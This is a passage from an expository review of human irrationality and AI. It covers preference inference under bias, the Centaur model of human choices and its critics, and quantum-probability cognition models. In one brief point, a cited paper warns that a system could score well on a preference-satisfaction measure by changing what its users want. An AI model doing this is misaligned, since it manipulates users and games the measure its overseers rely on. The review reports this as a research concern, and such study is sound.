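*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. It explains behaviour with a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

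Someone who orders tea every morning may want tea and be good at getting what they want, may hate tea and always fail to avoid it, or may want nothing and order it by fixed habit. Watching them in more cafés doesn't show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to fit whatever they order.

Scientists often choose between such explanations by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner together, and find that the absurd explanations are among the simplest. "They want nothing and act by habit" takes little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to contain. A realistic explanation probably needs more, since it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, though they argue this only informally and state it as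 a conjecture. But they show that reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't even distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

People constantly infer each other's goals, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. A machine needs these assumptions too, but it can't learn them from observing behaviour alone.

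### Learning the biases or building them in

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether the planner can be learned from data. The researchers simulated characters moving around a grid to collect rewards, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. A neural network learned how the characters planned, and the researchers used it to infer what each character wanted. The table gives the share of the possible reward that a planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals, averaged over all the characters.

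| Method | Reward collected |
|---|---|
| Assume the character is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assume the character is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and goals together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner and goals together from scratch | 2.6% |

The bottom row shows the identification problem in practice. Learning worked only when the researchers supplied some of the goals or began by assuming that the characters were close to rational. The network also planned less accurately than an exact calculation. For a perfectly rational character, the learned planners collected about 87 per cent of the reward, compared with 98 per cent for the exact method.

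A known bias can make a person's goals easier to infer. Someone who always picks the better of two answers reveals only which one is better, while someone who picks it 73 per cent of the time also reveals a gap of 1 in value. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same advantage with several simulated biases. In one test, a driver who planned far ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however much they liked speed, so their driving revealed almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver swerved off the road to overtake if they liked speed enough, and merged normally otherwise. But treating a biased person as noisily rational could give worse results than making no inference. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was often still better than assuming noisy rationality.

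*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) built a bias from psychology into training. It used prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains. The method needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. It compares the answer's score with a reference point, then converts the difference into a value using an S-shaped curve. On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat DPO, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the theory's original curve with one that is easier to compute, left out its account of how people distort probabilities, and turned loss aversion into adjustable settings. The method's success is therefore weak evidence that raters judge answers as prospect theory describes.

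More recent work lets the bias vary from one choice to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, asked a language model how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, such as the conjunction fallacy, and lowered β for suspect choices so that they counted for less. In tests on simulated ratings, three quarters of which favoured the biased answer, the resulting model gave the unbiased answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training and about 2 per cent after training with a fixed β. The improvement over a fixed β was more than 80 percentage points for biases that the judging model detected more than 85 per cent of the time, but at most 1 point for four biases that it detected little better than chance.

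The judging model supplies the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say are necessary. Given the Linda problem, it would discount a vote for "feminist bank teller" even if the rater, like many of Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students, had not read "probable" in the mathematical sense. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have found people to be less rational.

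Two other proposals change what a choice is taken to show. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) uses a later form of prospect theory to learn preferences for a simulated robot moving among people. When the simulated raters were sensitive to risk, this method recovered their goals better than one that assumed expected utility, but nobody has tried it with real raters. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with half-finished answers, which people judge partly by where they expect them to lead. A reward model that adds up only what an answer has achieved so far will misrepresent those judgements.

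### Whether simple scores are enough

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so any scores that rank them correctly will do, even if the percentages they imply are wrong. They compared the Bradley–Terry model with ordinary classifiers, which also aim to get the order right, in more than 12,000 experimental setups. Their argument is strong when a reward model picks the best of several answers written by a system, because neither random errors nor an equal bonus for coming first changes the ranking.

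The size of the gap matters when developers use the scores for training. If standard RLHF reaches its optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(score ÷ penalty), where the penalty is for straying from the original model. If the model was equally likely to write A or B and the penalty is 0.1, the gap of 0.20 from the made-up example makes A e² = 7.4 times as likely as B. The model then writes A 88 per cent of the time, even though the raters split only 55 to 45 and their majority changed with the order.

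A ranking can also be wrong because the score does not account for who is asking. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers that used their personal details with answers that did not. On the pairs with a clear preference, existing reward models predicted the choice 58.8 per cent of the time on average, even with those details in their input. A model trained on choices of this kind, using features such as whether an answer made unwarranted personal assumptions, reached 72.8 per cent.

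In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the view that an AI system should satisfy one person's preferences, or the combined preferences of many, as fully as possible. They argue that people form preferences from more basic values and reasons, which a ranking of outcomes doesn't capture. They propose that an AI system instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and negotiated by the people it affects. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly by using the system. A system could therefore score well on a measure of satisfied preferences by changing what its users want, and the measure would not distinguish this from serving them.

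This objection is strongest for contested questions, where people may have no settled preference to measure. It is weaker when one answer is plainly better, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. Agreed standards would still require raters, because somebody has to judge whether a particular answer is harmful or helpful by those standards. The PluriHarms raters were already making that kind of judgement, and some of them changed their ratings when the wording changed.

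## Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices

In 2025 a team led by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, who had earlier tested GPT-3 on psychology problems, published Centaur, a model that predicts what people will do next. It learns directly from records of their choices, with no rules of probability or utility written in. Unlike a system that infers what people want, it does not have to separate their goals from their mistakes.

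### Training on 160 experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe building Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta. They took 160 psychology experiments with public records of every choice and rewrote them by hand as text. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making, such as slot-machine games and gambles. Each text records one person's whole session, with the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose.

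Llama could already predict the next piece of a text, so training counted only its errors in predicting the human choices. Binz and colleagues left Llama's parameters unchanged and added small corrections to its layers, with 0.15 per cent as many parameters as the original model. One pass through the data took about five days on one graphics processor. Longer training led to overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training data that don't carry over to new data.

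The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They measured fit by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to the choices people actually made, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random between two options scores ln 2 = 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44 on the held-back participants, the same as a model that gave every actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, since e^(−0.44) = 0.64. The equivalent figure is 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

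| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options to learn about instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the second test, people choose a magic carpet that usually flies to one of two mountains, then a genie who may give them a coin. Psych-101 has the same task with spaceships and aliens. The third test changes a game with two slot machines into one with three apple trees. The cognitive model did little better on this test than guessing, which scores 1.10. The last test is the furthest from the training data because Psych-101 contains no experiments on logical reasoning.

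Centaur can also simulate a participant through a whole experiment, with its own choices fed back as input. In one slot-machine game it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In the spaceship task its simulated players varied in how they learned, much as people do. In another test it predicted people's moves in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but an artificial player's moves with only 35 per cent. The 64 per cent figure comes from this one study, though Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives it as the model's best accuracy across the experiments.

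### What the comparison with cognitive models leaves out

A table in the preprint, *Centaur* (2024), groups the experiments into 40 kinds of task, eight of which had no cognitive model to compare with. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the existing models in 30 of the other 32, and worse in two, a slot-machine game and a test of grammar. But critics and admirers often repeat that it beat the existing models in all but one experiment.

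Centaur also had an advantage in many of the comparisons it won. It read each person's earlier choices before predicting the next one, so it could adapt to someone who was unusually cautious. The cognitive models used one set of parameters for everybody. Some of them learn from the rewards in a game, but the ones for gambles ignore the person's earlier choices. When Binz and colleagues hid the earlier choices from Centaur, it only matched the cognitive models on the two datasets they tested, one of gambles and one of choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. A fairer test would let the cognitive models adjust to each person too.

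### Conjunctions, question order and unknown facts

Psych-101 contains the weather judgements that Zhu and colleagues collected for the Bayesian Sampler, with 19,740 answers from 128 people. The preprint prints part of one person's session, in which they gave "typical and not normal" weather a probability of 30 per cent and "not normal" weather only 20 per cent, which is a conjunction fallacy. They made the corresponding error for "or" by rating "typical" at 70 per cent and "typical or not normal" at 50 per cent. None of the 40 kinds of task in Psych-101 is the Linda problem, a pair of opinion questions asked in both orders, or a choice made both with and without knowing a fact.

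On these judgements Centaur scored 2.37 and Llama 2.64, equivalent to giving the exact number each person typed a probability of 9 and 7 per cent respectively. Both are far better than picking from 0 to 100 at random, but some of the improvement could come from predicting round numbers, which people favour. The scores don't show whether Centaur reproduces the fallacy, and the table has no cognitive model for this task, not even the Bayesian Sampler. A direct test would be to have Centaur answer all the questions itself and compare the number of fallacies it commits with the number people commit.

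Psych-101 also includes a problem similar to Allais's example. People choose between an 80 per cent chance of 4 points and 3 points for certain, then between a 20 per cent chance of 4 points and a 25 per cent chance of 3. Both chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so under expected utility the preference should stay the same, but many people switch. On the experiment that includes these choices, Centaur scored 0.53 and a version of prospect theory scored 0.61.

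Centaur has not been tested for the disjunction effect. Binz and colleagues tried it on economic games outside Psych-101, but they report no comparison between players who knew the other player's move and players who didn't. Question-order effects would be easy to test, because Centaur's earlier answers are part of its input and can change its later ones.

### Predictions without the instructions

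In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still predicted choices much better than the cognitive models did. But Centaur might have inferred the task from what was left.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, therefore went further, altering the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. One version deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial, and another replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks in both versions. A third version kept only the sequence of people's choices, with no description of what the choices were about, and Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two tasks.

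Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate responses. The instruction to output J is weak evidence for this. The people in the records never received that instruction, and their earlier choices don't follow it, so a good forecaster would expect their later choices not to follow it either. The bare sequences are stronger evidence, because they show that much of what Centaur predicts can come from response habits unrelated to the task. They also show that the cognitive models set a low standard. Centaur did use the rest of the text, though, since its predictions were significantly worse in all three altered versions than in the original. Liu and Ding accept that their results don't invalidate the general approach.

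In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) report that Centaur behaves in "wildly implausible" ways when an experiment is changed slightly or the instructions are absurd, because it has none of the basic limits of human cognition. They also argue that a good average score doesn't show whether the model reproduces the particular effects that psychologists use to choose between theories, and the weather judgements are an example of this.

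### Predicting and explaining

Even perfect predictions of people's choices would not show how people decide. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs is not evidence of the same mental process. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur could probably learn any data with some regularity in it. For example, it could learn that memories become easier to recall as time passes if the data contained that pattern, although no serious theory of memory allows it. If Centaur predicted badly, nobody would know whether the cause was the data, the training method or some of its 70 billion parameters.

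Orr and colleagues also point out that people and Centaur did different tasks. In one experiment, people saw coloured shapes on a screen and had to react quickly, while Centaur read sentences naming the colours. Nobody has tested people on the text version to check that they respond the same way. Orr and colleagues still praise Psych-101 as a resource, and they note that before publication Binz and colleagues toned down the preprint's claim to have a unified model of cognition.

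Binz and colleagues base their case for Centaur's scientific value on an example in the original paper. People chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in steps, to describe how participants decided. Its proposed rule was to pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formal model, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. People had made these choices by picking the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert had rated it good.

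They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies. One counts every good rating as 1. The other counts them as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from the most to the least reliable expert. Suppose someone gives the second strategy a weight of 0.8. A product that only the best expert likes scores

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1,

and a product that only the two least reliable experts like scores

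0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7.

This person usually picks the first product, although it has fewer good ratings. The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, with only two adjustable numbers per person, the weight and the amount of noise. The researchers used Centaur to find out which choices were predictable and supplied the explanation themselves. The result also supports the worry about the earlier comparisons, because here the simple model was fitted to each person separately and Centaur's advantage disappeared.

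A written-down model like this one needs little data. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, and Huang and colleagues fitted their election models to 78 answers from each person. Centaur needed over ten million choices, in addition to the text Meta used to train Llama. But it can make predictions for a new experiment without further data.

The two approaches also differ on untested cases. The model of expert ratings makes a definite prediction for any new pair of products but none for a gamble. Some written-down models also rule out results in advance, as the quantum model does with the QQ equality. Centaur gives a probability for any choice that someone can describe in text, but we have to run it to find out what it predicts, and it rules out no result beforehand. The written-down model isn't necessarily more accurate in new cases, since Centaur's forecast was much better with the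 three apple trees.

A later paper, *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), describes a language model that writes out its reasoning before predicting a choice between gambles and is rewarded in training for accurate predictions. Its explanations mostly mention expected value and risk aversion. Psychologists can read and test them as theories, but an explanation that leads to the right prediction may not describe what people were thinking. Binz and colleagues have invited other researchers to contribute to a larger dataset, Psych-201. They want to add social psychology, economic games and details of the participants, such as age and personality.

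### Models that expect people to be rational

Language models without this kind of training tend to predict that people will choose more rationally than they do. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems from a dataset that is also part of Psych-101, and at least 15 people had answered each problem.

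When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Part of this gap comes from the format, because GPT-4o named one option per problem while the human figure was the share of people who chose each option, and shares can't follow an all-or-nothing rule as closely. But all five models showed the same bias when they reasoned in steps, and it was stronger in the more capable ones. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

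By one measure, reasoning improved GPT-4o's predictions, raising their correlation with people's choices from 0.48 to 0.61. Calculating expected values helps because people also respond to them, though less consistently than the model does.

These models date from 2024, but the problem may have persisted. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025) reports a later study in which AI systems overestimated how rational and strategically sophisticated people are.

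### Simulated respondents, tutors and assistants

Researchers and companies would like to use language models in place of some survey respondents, which requires the right spread of answers as well as the right average. If 60 per cent of people would accept a gamble, a model that always gives the majority's answer will accept it 100 per cent of the time. Its answers would not show a shift of a few points, like the order effect in the Clinton–Gore poll. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models from OpenAI and DeepSeek followed expected value with almost no variation in a gambling task. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that groups of models are more alike, and more inclined to cooperate, than groups of people.

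Describing the respondent to the model doesn't solve the problem. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two ChatGPT models were given people's age, gender, education and income and predicted their choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more cautious choices than people made. Their predictions were less accurate in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the language the respondents used every day.

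Centaur's simulated players vary more realistically, but it isn't ready to replace survey respondents either. Psych-101 contains few details about its participants, who come mostly from Western, educated populations, and it records choices in experiments more than opinions. An invented respondent also has no real earlier answers for Centaur to use, and Centaur's advantage with gambles came from having those answers. Binz and colleagues suggest the more modest use of testing experimental designs before running them with people. Orr and colleagues likewise recommend applications where errors would do little harm.

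A tutor has to anticipate particular mistakes. If it predicts that students will reason correctly, it will have no explanation ready for a student who chooses "feminist bank teller" in the Linda problem. Records of people's errors, like those in the weather judgements, could help, but a model that predicts such data well on average may still miss the error a particular student makes.

For assistants, the greater risk is misreading what a choice means. Suppose a user turns down an investment with a good expected return. An assistant that assumes the user is rational may conclude that they don't care much about money, when they are actually afraid of a loss. People may not notice such errors, because they also assume that others choose rationally. Liu and colleagues gave the models 47 cases in which someone chose one set of objects over others, and asked what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences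 correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges.

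## Machines that reason with quantum probability

Centaur learns people's inconsistencies from records of their choices. Some researchers have proposed building machines on quantum rules instead, so that the inconsistencies follow from how the machine calculates. Aerts, Czachor and Sozzo (2011), in *Quantum Interaction Approach in Cognition, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, argued that human thought has a classical layer and a quantum layer. They thought AI and robotics still faced fundamental problems because classical computation isn't powerful enough to do what the mind does. They didn't think such a machine would need quantum particles, and pointed to large devices, such as connected vessels of water, that show quantum-like behaviour. In another 2011 paper, Aerts and colleagues recommended quantum structures for information retrieval, but noted that nobody had yet used their approach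 in technology.

An ordinary computer can do any calculation that a quantum computer can, though sometimes far more slowly, so the claim about computing power is mistaken. Most models of this kind have so few dimensions that the difference in speed hardly matters. All the programs described below run on ordinary computers.

Uprety and Song (2018), in *Reconciling Irrational Human Behavior with AI based Decision Making*, proposed giving the machine the more specific job of detecting and predicting its users' biases. Besides the Linda problem, they used Tversky's 1977 finding that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. The distance between two points can't explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

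The quantum account represents China as a plane and North Korea as a line because people know more about China. To compare the two countries, the model projects the state vector onto one and then onto the other. If the vector starts equally close to both, it turns through the smallest angle between them when it goes from the line to the plane. When it goes from the plane to the line, it usually turns through a larger angle and loses more length, so the similarity is lower. Uprety and Song call such models parameter-free, but someone still has to choose the dimensions, the angle and the starting vector. Their paper is a proposal and reports no test on users.

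### A Bayesian network with interference

Moreira and Wichert (2016), in *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*, built a program that does make numerical predictions. It keeps the diagram of a Bayesian network but replaces each probability with an amplitude, a number with a size and an angle. The square of the size is the probability. When two routes lead to the same outcome, the network adds their amplitudes before squaring, which gives

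route 1 + route 2 + 2√(route 1 × route 2) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two amplitudes. The last term is the interference. At 90 degrees the cosine is 0 and the network is classical.

For Shafir and Tversky's Prisoner's Dilemma, the network has to predict how often people defect when they don't know the other player's move. It starts from the defection rates when people know that the other player has defected (97 per cent) or cooperated (84 per cent). Moreira and Wichert assume that the other player is equally likely to do either. The two routes to defecting, one for each move by the other player, then have probabilities of 0.485 and 0.42, and the two routes to cooperating have probabilities of 0.015 and 0.08.

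Users of earlier quantum models chose θ to match the result they wanted to explain. Moreira and Wichert calculate it from the known cases. They treat (0.485, 0.42) and (0.015, 0.08) as two arrows and join their tips to make a triangle. The angle between the arrows is 38.5 degrees, and the other two corners are 136.5 and 5.0 degrees. The rule uses the ratio (38.5 − 5.0) ÷ 136.5 = 0.245. Because this is above 0.2, θ is 180 degrees minus half the angle between the arrows, or about 160.8 degrees. The network then gives

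defect: 0.905 + 2√(0.485 × 0.42) × cos 160.8° = 0.0528

cooperate: 0.095 + 2√(0.015 × 0.08) × cos 160.8° = 0.0296.

These values don't add up to 1, so the network divides each by their sum. The predicted defection rate is 0.0528 ÷ 0.0824 = 64 per cent, close to the observed 63 per cent.

Most of this success comes from the cut-off of 0.2. For a ratio between 0 and 0.2, the rule subtracts the whole angle between the arrows from 180 degrees, which would have given a defection rate of 83 per cent. For a ratio below 0, the rule sets θ to 180 degrees, which would have given 8 per cent. Moreira and Wichert chose the cut-offs using published results for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the two-stage gamble, then tested the network on the same two games. Three of its four main predictions for the Prisoner's Dilemma were within two percentage points of the observed rates, but the fourth was 80 per cent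 when the observed rate was 66.

The network failed more badly on Rachel Croson's experiment, in which participants guessed the other player's move instead of learning it. Defection rates averaged 67 per cent after one guess, 32 per cent after the other, and 30 per cent when participants weren't asked to guess. With these figures, the network predicts that between 49 and 51 per cent will defect when no guess is requested, whatever single angle it uses.

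The final division also departs from quantum theory. In the standard quantum model, any probability that interference removes from defection must be added to cooperation, which keeps defection in this game at 81 per cent or more. In this network, interference reduces both probabilities, and the division then brings their total back to 1. Wichert, Moreira and Bruza (2020) themselves criticise this step in *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, saying that its interpretation is unclear and that it produces extremely skewed results. They propose a "law of balance" in its place.

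Classical Bayesian networks are practical because they need few numbers, but Moreira and Wichert calculate that a quantum-like network with N yes-or-no variables has 2^N angles, or more than a million for twenty variables. A rule can set the angles automatically, but its cut-offs came from problems with two variables, and Moreira and Wichert found no data on larger problems to test it. *The Dutch's Real World Financial Institute* (2017) applies the same kind of network to finance, and also requires analysing the data before setting the interference terms.

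### Searching for words and representing sentences

Search engines put the geometry to more practical use. Many retrieval programs represent words and documents as arrows and look for documents whose arrows point in nearly the same direction as the query's. Aerts and colleagues describe how Dominic Widdows and Stanley Peters used right angles to represent "not". Suppose the arrow for "java" has the coordinates 0.8 for coffee and 0.6 for programming. For the query "java, not programming", the program removes the part along "programming", leaving (0.8, 0), and ranks documents by how closely they match what is left. A classical filter would discard every document that contains the word "programming", including a guide to coffee that mentions it once, and keep software manuals that don't contain it.

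This version of "not" worked better than the classical filter in document retrieval experiments. But the comparison doesn't show that the program needs quantum logic, because the classical filter doesn't use arrows, and removing one arrow's component along another is ordinary geometry. In 2004 Keith van Rijsbergen showed that the main vector, probabilistic and logical models of retrieval all fit into the mathematical space that quantum theory uses. This helps theorists compare the models, but it doesn't make any of them more accurate.

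Word order is a harder problem. If a program represents a sentence by adding up the arrows for its words, "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" come out the same. Aerts, Czachor and Sozzo recommend tensor products, which physicists use to describe several particles together and which Paul Smolensky had introduced into neural networks in 1990. The program multiplies every coordinate of a role by every coordinate of the word that fills it. Let the attacker's role and Mary both be (1, 0), and the victim's role and John both be (0, 1). Then

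Mary hit John: (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

John hit Mary: (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0).

Each state is just a list of four numbers, though a physicist would call both entangled. The method solves the problem of word order, but so would any other encoding that records who did what.

### A classifier that forgets the picture

In *Bayes or Heisenberg*, Tresp, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an image classifier follows the quantum rule for answering questions. They used 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each picture, the classifier gave a specific label from 200 options, such as "chihuahua", and a general one from 16, such as "animal". It did this in both orders.

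A standard neural network first turned the picture into a list of numbers, which served as the program's state. In the projective version, each answer replaced the state with the stored numbers for that label, much as a quantum measurement moves the state vector onto the axis of the answer. The alternative version added the label's numbers to the state and kept the rest.

Changing the order of the labels changed the specific label for 93.6 per cent of pictures in the projective version and 22.9 per cent in the alternative. It changed the general label for 30.3 and 15.3 per cent, respectively. In one example, the projective program correctly labelled a chihuahua when it gave the specific label first, but called the dog a tarantula when it had to say "animal" first. After it said "animal", its state contained only the typical features of an animal and no information from the picture.

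People's order effects are much weaker than this. Someone who has just called a dog an animal can still see that it is a dog, and in the Clinton–Gore poll the percentages moved by less than ten points. The projective program fails because it replaces all its earlier information with a single list of numbers, as in the flat quantum model, where each answer is a single axis. A model with more dimensions could keep more of that information.

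The alternative is also less quantum. Its exact form is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian updating and has no order effects. Tresp and colleagues approximate it with a neural network and restrict the possible labels, and in that version order still matters somewhat because the first label can affect the choice of the second. The test measured consistency between orders, so a program that gave every picture the same label would have scored perfectly.

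### Language as a wave

Nebli, Saadatdoorabi and Yam (2026), in *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics*, designed a model that predicts the next word in a text from a state made of amplitudes. Each new word rotates the state. After "The bank was", the state contains amplitudes for both a financial institution and the edge of a river. If the next word is "steep", the rotation should make the amplitudes for the financial meaning cancel and those for the river reinforce each other. The model calculates the probability of each next word by squaring a projection of the state.

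The argument for this design is a theorem about memory. Nebli and colleagues construct artificial tasks that their kind of model can perform with N amplitudes. A real-valued model that also updates its state by rotation and has a standard output layer needs at least N² − 2 dimensions. For N = 32, the real-valued model needs at least 1,022 real numbers, while theirs needs 64, two for each amplitude. The lower limit depends on a mathematical condition about the tasks that they assume but don't prove, and the proof covers a simplified version of their model.

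The advantage comes from squaring a sum of amplitudes, which produces a term for every pair, so the output can depend on about N² combinations. The rival's output layer only computes a weighted sum of its N numbers. Nebli and colleagues accept that a real-valued model with a squared output might do as well, and that their limit doesn't apply to one with an extra layer before the output. Their result therefore doesn't show that language models need complex numbers.

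They ran no experiments, and the theorem doesn't establish whether training would find the right settings or whether real language contains tasks of this kind. In earlier tests, complex-valued networks did better than real-valued ones on some problems involving natural waves, such as music and medical scans, but Nebli and colleagues note that real-valued networks have sometimes matched them when both had the same number of parameters. A fair test of the new model would also match the number of parameters.

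### Whether such a machine would lose money

If a machine's probabilities break the classical rules, someone may be able to exploit it with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the machine money however things turn out. Suppose a machine uses the two-dimensional quantum model of the Linda problem, which gives "feminist bank teller" a probability of 0.093 and "bank teller" 0.024. It should be willing to buy for $9.30 a ticket that pays $100 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and to sell for $2.40 a ticket that pays $100 if she is a bank teller. With both bets, it loses at least $6.90 whatever is true of Linda.

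| Linda is | Ticket bought | Ticket sold | Total with prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| a feminist bank teller | +$100 | −$100 | −$6.90 |
| a bank teller but not a feminist | $0 | −$100 | −$106.90 |
| not a bank teller | $0 | $0 | −$6.90 |

The machine loses at least $6.90 in every case. By the Dutch book theorem, nobody can construct such a set of bets against someone whose prices follow classical probability.

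Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues (2017), in *The rational status of quantum cognition*, argue that quantum probability gives the same protection against a certain loss. In their account, "Is Linda a bank teller?" is a different question when it follows a question about feminism. Each set of questions that a person can answer together has its own classical table of probabilities. If a judge settles the two tickets as separate questions, the ticket on "feminist bank teller" can now win when the ticket on "bank teller" doesn't. The machine would then gain $93.10, so a loss is no longer certain.

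The condition is that the questions differ. Pothos and colleagues give the example of a baby, Eve, who sleeps on her front 90 per cent of the time. If nobody checks on her at 10 p.m., the chance of finding her on her back at 11 is 10 per cent. But checking wakes her, and she moves before going back to sleep. If, for illustration, she then ends up on her back 60 per cent of the time, the chance of finding her on her front at 10 and on her back at 11 is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 per cent. Her parents can therefore reasonably think this combination more likely than finding her on her back at 11 without an earlier check.

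The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman objected that Linda differs from Eve because there could be a register of people's jobs, and asking about feminism wouldn't change the entry. Pothos and colleagues accept this. They still count the usual answer to the Linda problem as a fallacy, along with the judgement that a Scandinavian is more likely to have blond hair and blue eyes than to have blond hair. In *What Is Rational and Irrational in Human Decision Making* (2021), Pothos, Waddup and colleagues repeat that the Linda judgement is irrational. They add that following a set of rules consistently doesn't make someone rational, since a person could consistently follow the rule "answer yes to every question".

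Participants might still be rational by their own standards if they took the question to mean something different in each context. The 2017 paper tested this with 600 people online, who estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers. The typical estimate was about 9 when the question appeared alone and 11 when it appeared on the same screen as the questions about feminists and feminist bank tellers. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.043). It is also weak evidence of a change in meaning, because people had just given a high number for feminists, which may have raised their next answer.

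A more basic objection is that quantum probabilities pass the test because they are classical within each set of compatible questions. The test doesn't limit how the probabilities in one set relate to those in another, which is what quantum theory adds. Any other rule for connecting the sets would pass too, including a Markov model of how checking disturbs Eve. Pothos and colleagues acknowledge that classical probability can handle changing contexts, but they consider the quantum version better because it specifies in advance how the contexts are related. That is a reason to prefer it as a theory of behaviour, but it doesn't give the machine any extra protection from losing bets.

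Whether the machine would be irrational therefore depends on what its probabilities describe. A program that used the Linda model to price bets on facts in a public register would lose money to anyone who noticed the inconsistency in its prices. A program that predicts how people will answer avoids this risk, because a person saying yes when asked first and the same person saying yes when asked second are different events and can have different probabilities. Uprety and Song's machine could use quantum formulas to forecast its users' mistakes and ordinary probability for everything else.

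### Copying irrationality to make AI more creative

*Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* (2025) gives a different reason for departing from classical rules. It cites evidence that image generators and language models produce less varied work when trained on earlier models' output. It argues that the conjunction fallacy can reflect sensitivity to context, and that creativity is a balance between chaotic and focused thinking. Brain scans provide some support for this view of creativity, since a network active in spontaneous thought and one that controls attention work together during creative tasks.

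The article's argument about the conjunction fallacy is weaker. It relies partly on the claim that classical probability applies only to endlessly repeatable events, and the article suggests Bayesian methods as an alternative. But Bayesian methods apply the same classical rules to single events, so the conjunction rule still holds. The article also cites Hertwig and Gigerenzer's evidence that people often don't read "probable" in the mathematical sense. If that explains their answers, they interpreted an ambiguous word reasonably, and a machine would have no irrationality to copy.

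The article's main example from AI is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses words. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each and rescales the results to add up to 1, giving 0.67 and 0.33. The less likely word now appears more often, which can make the text more original or worse. But the new probabilities still obey every rule of classical probability, so a model can produce unusual ideas without wrongly estimating how likely anything is.

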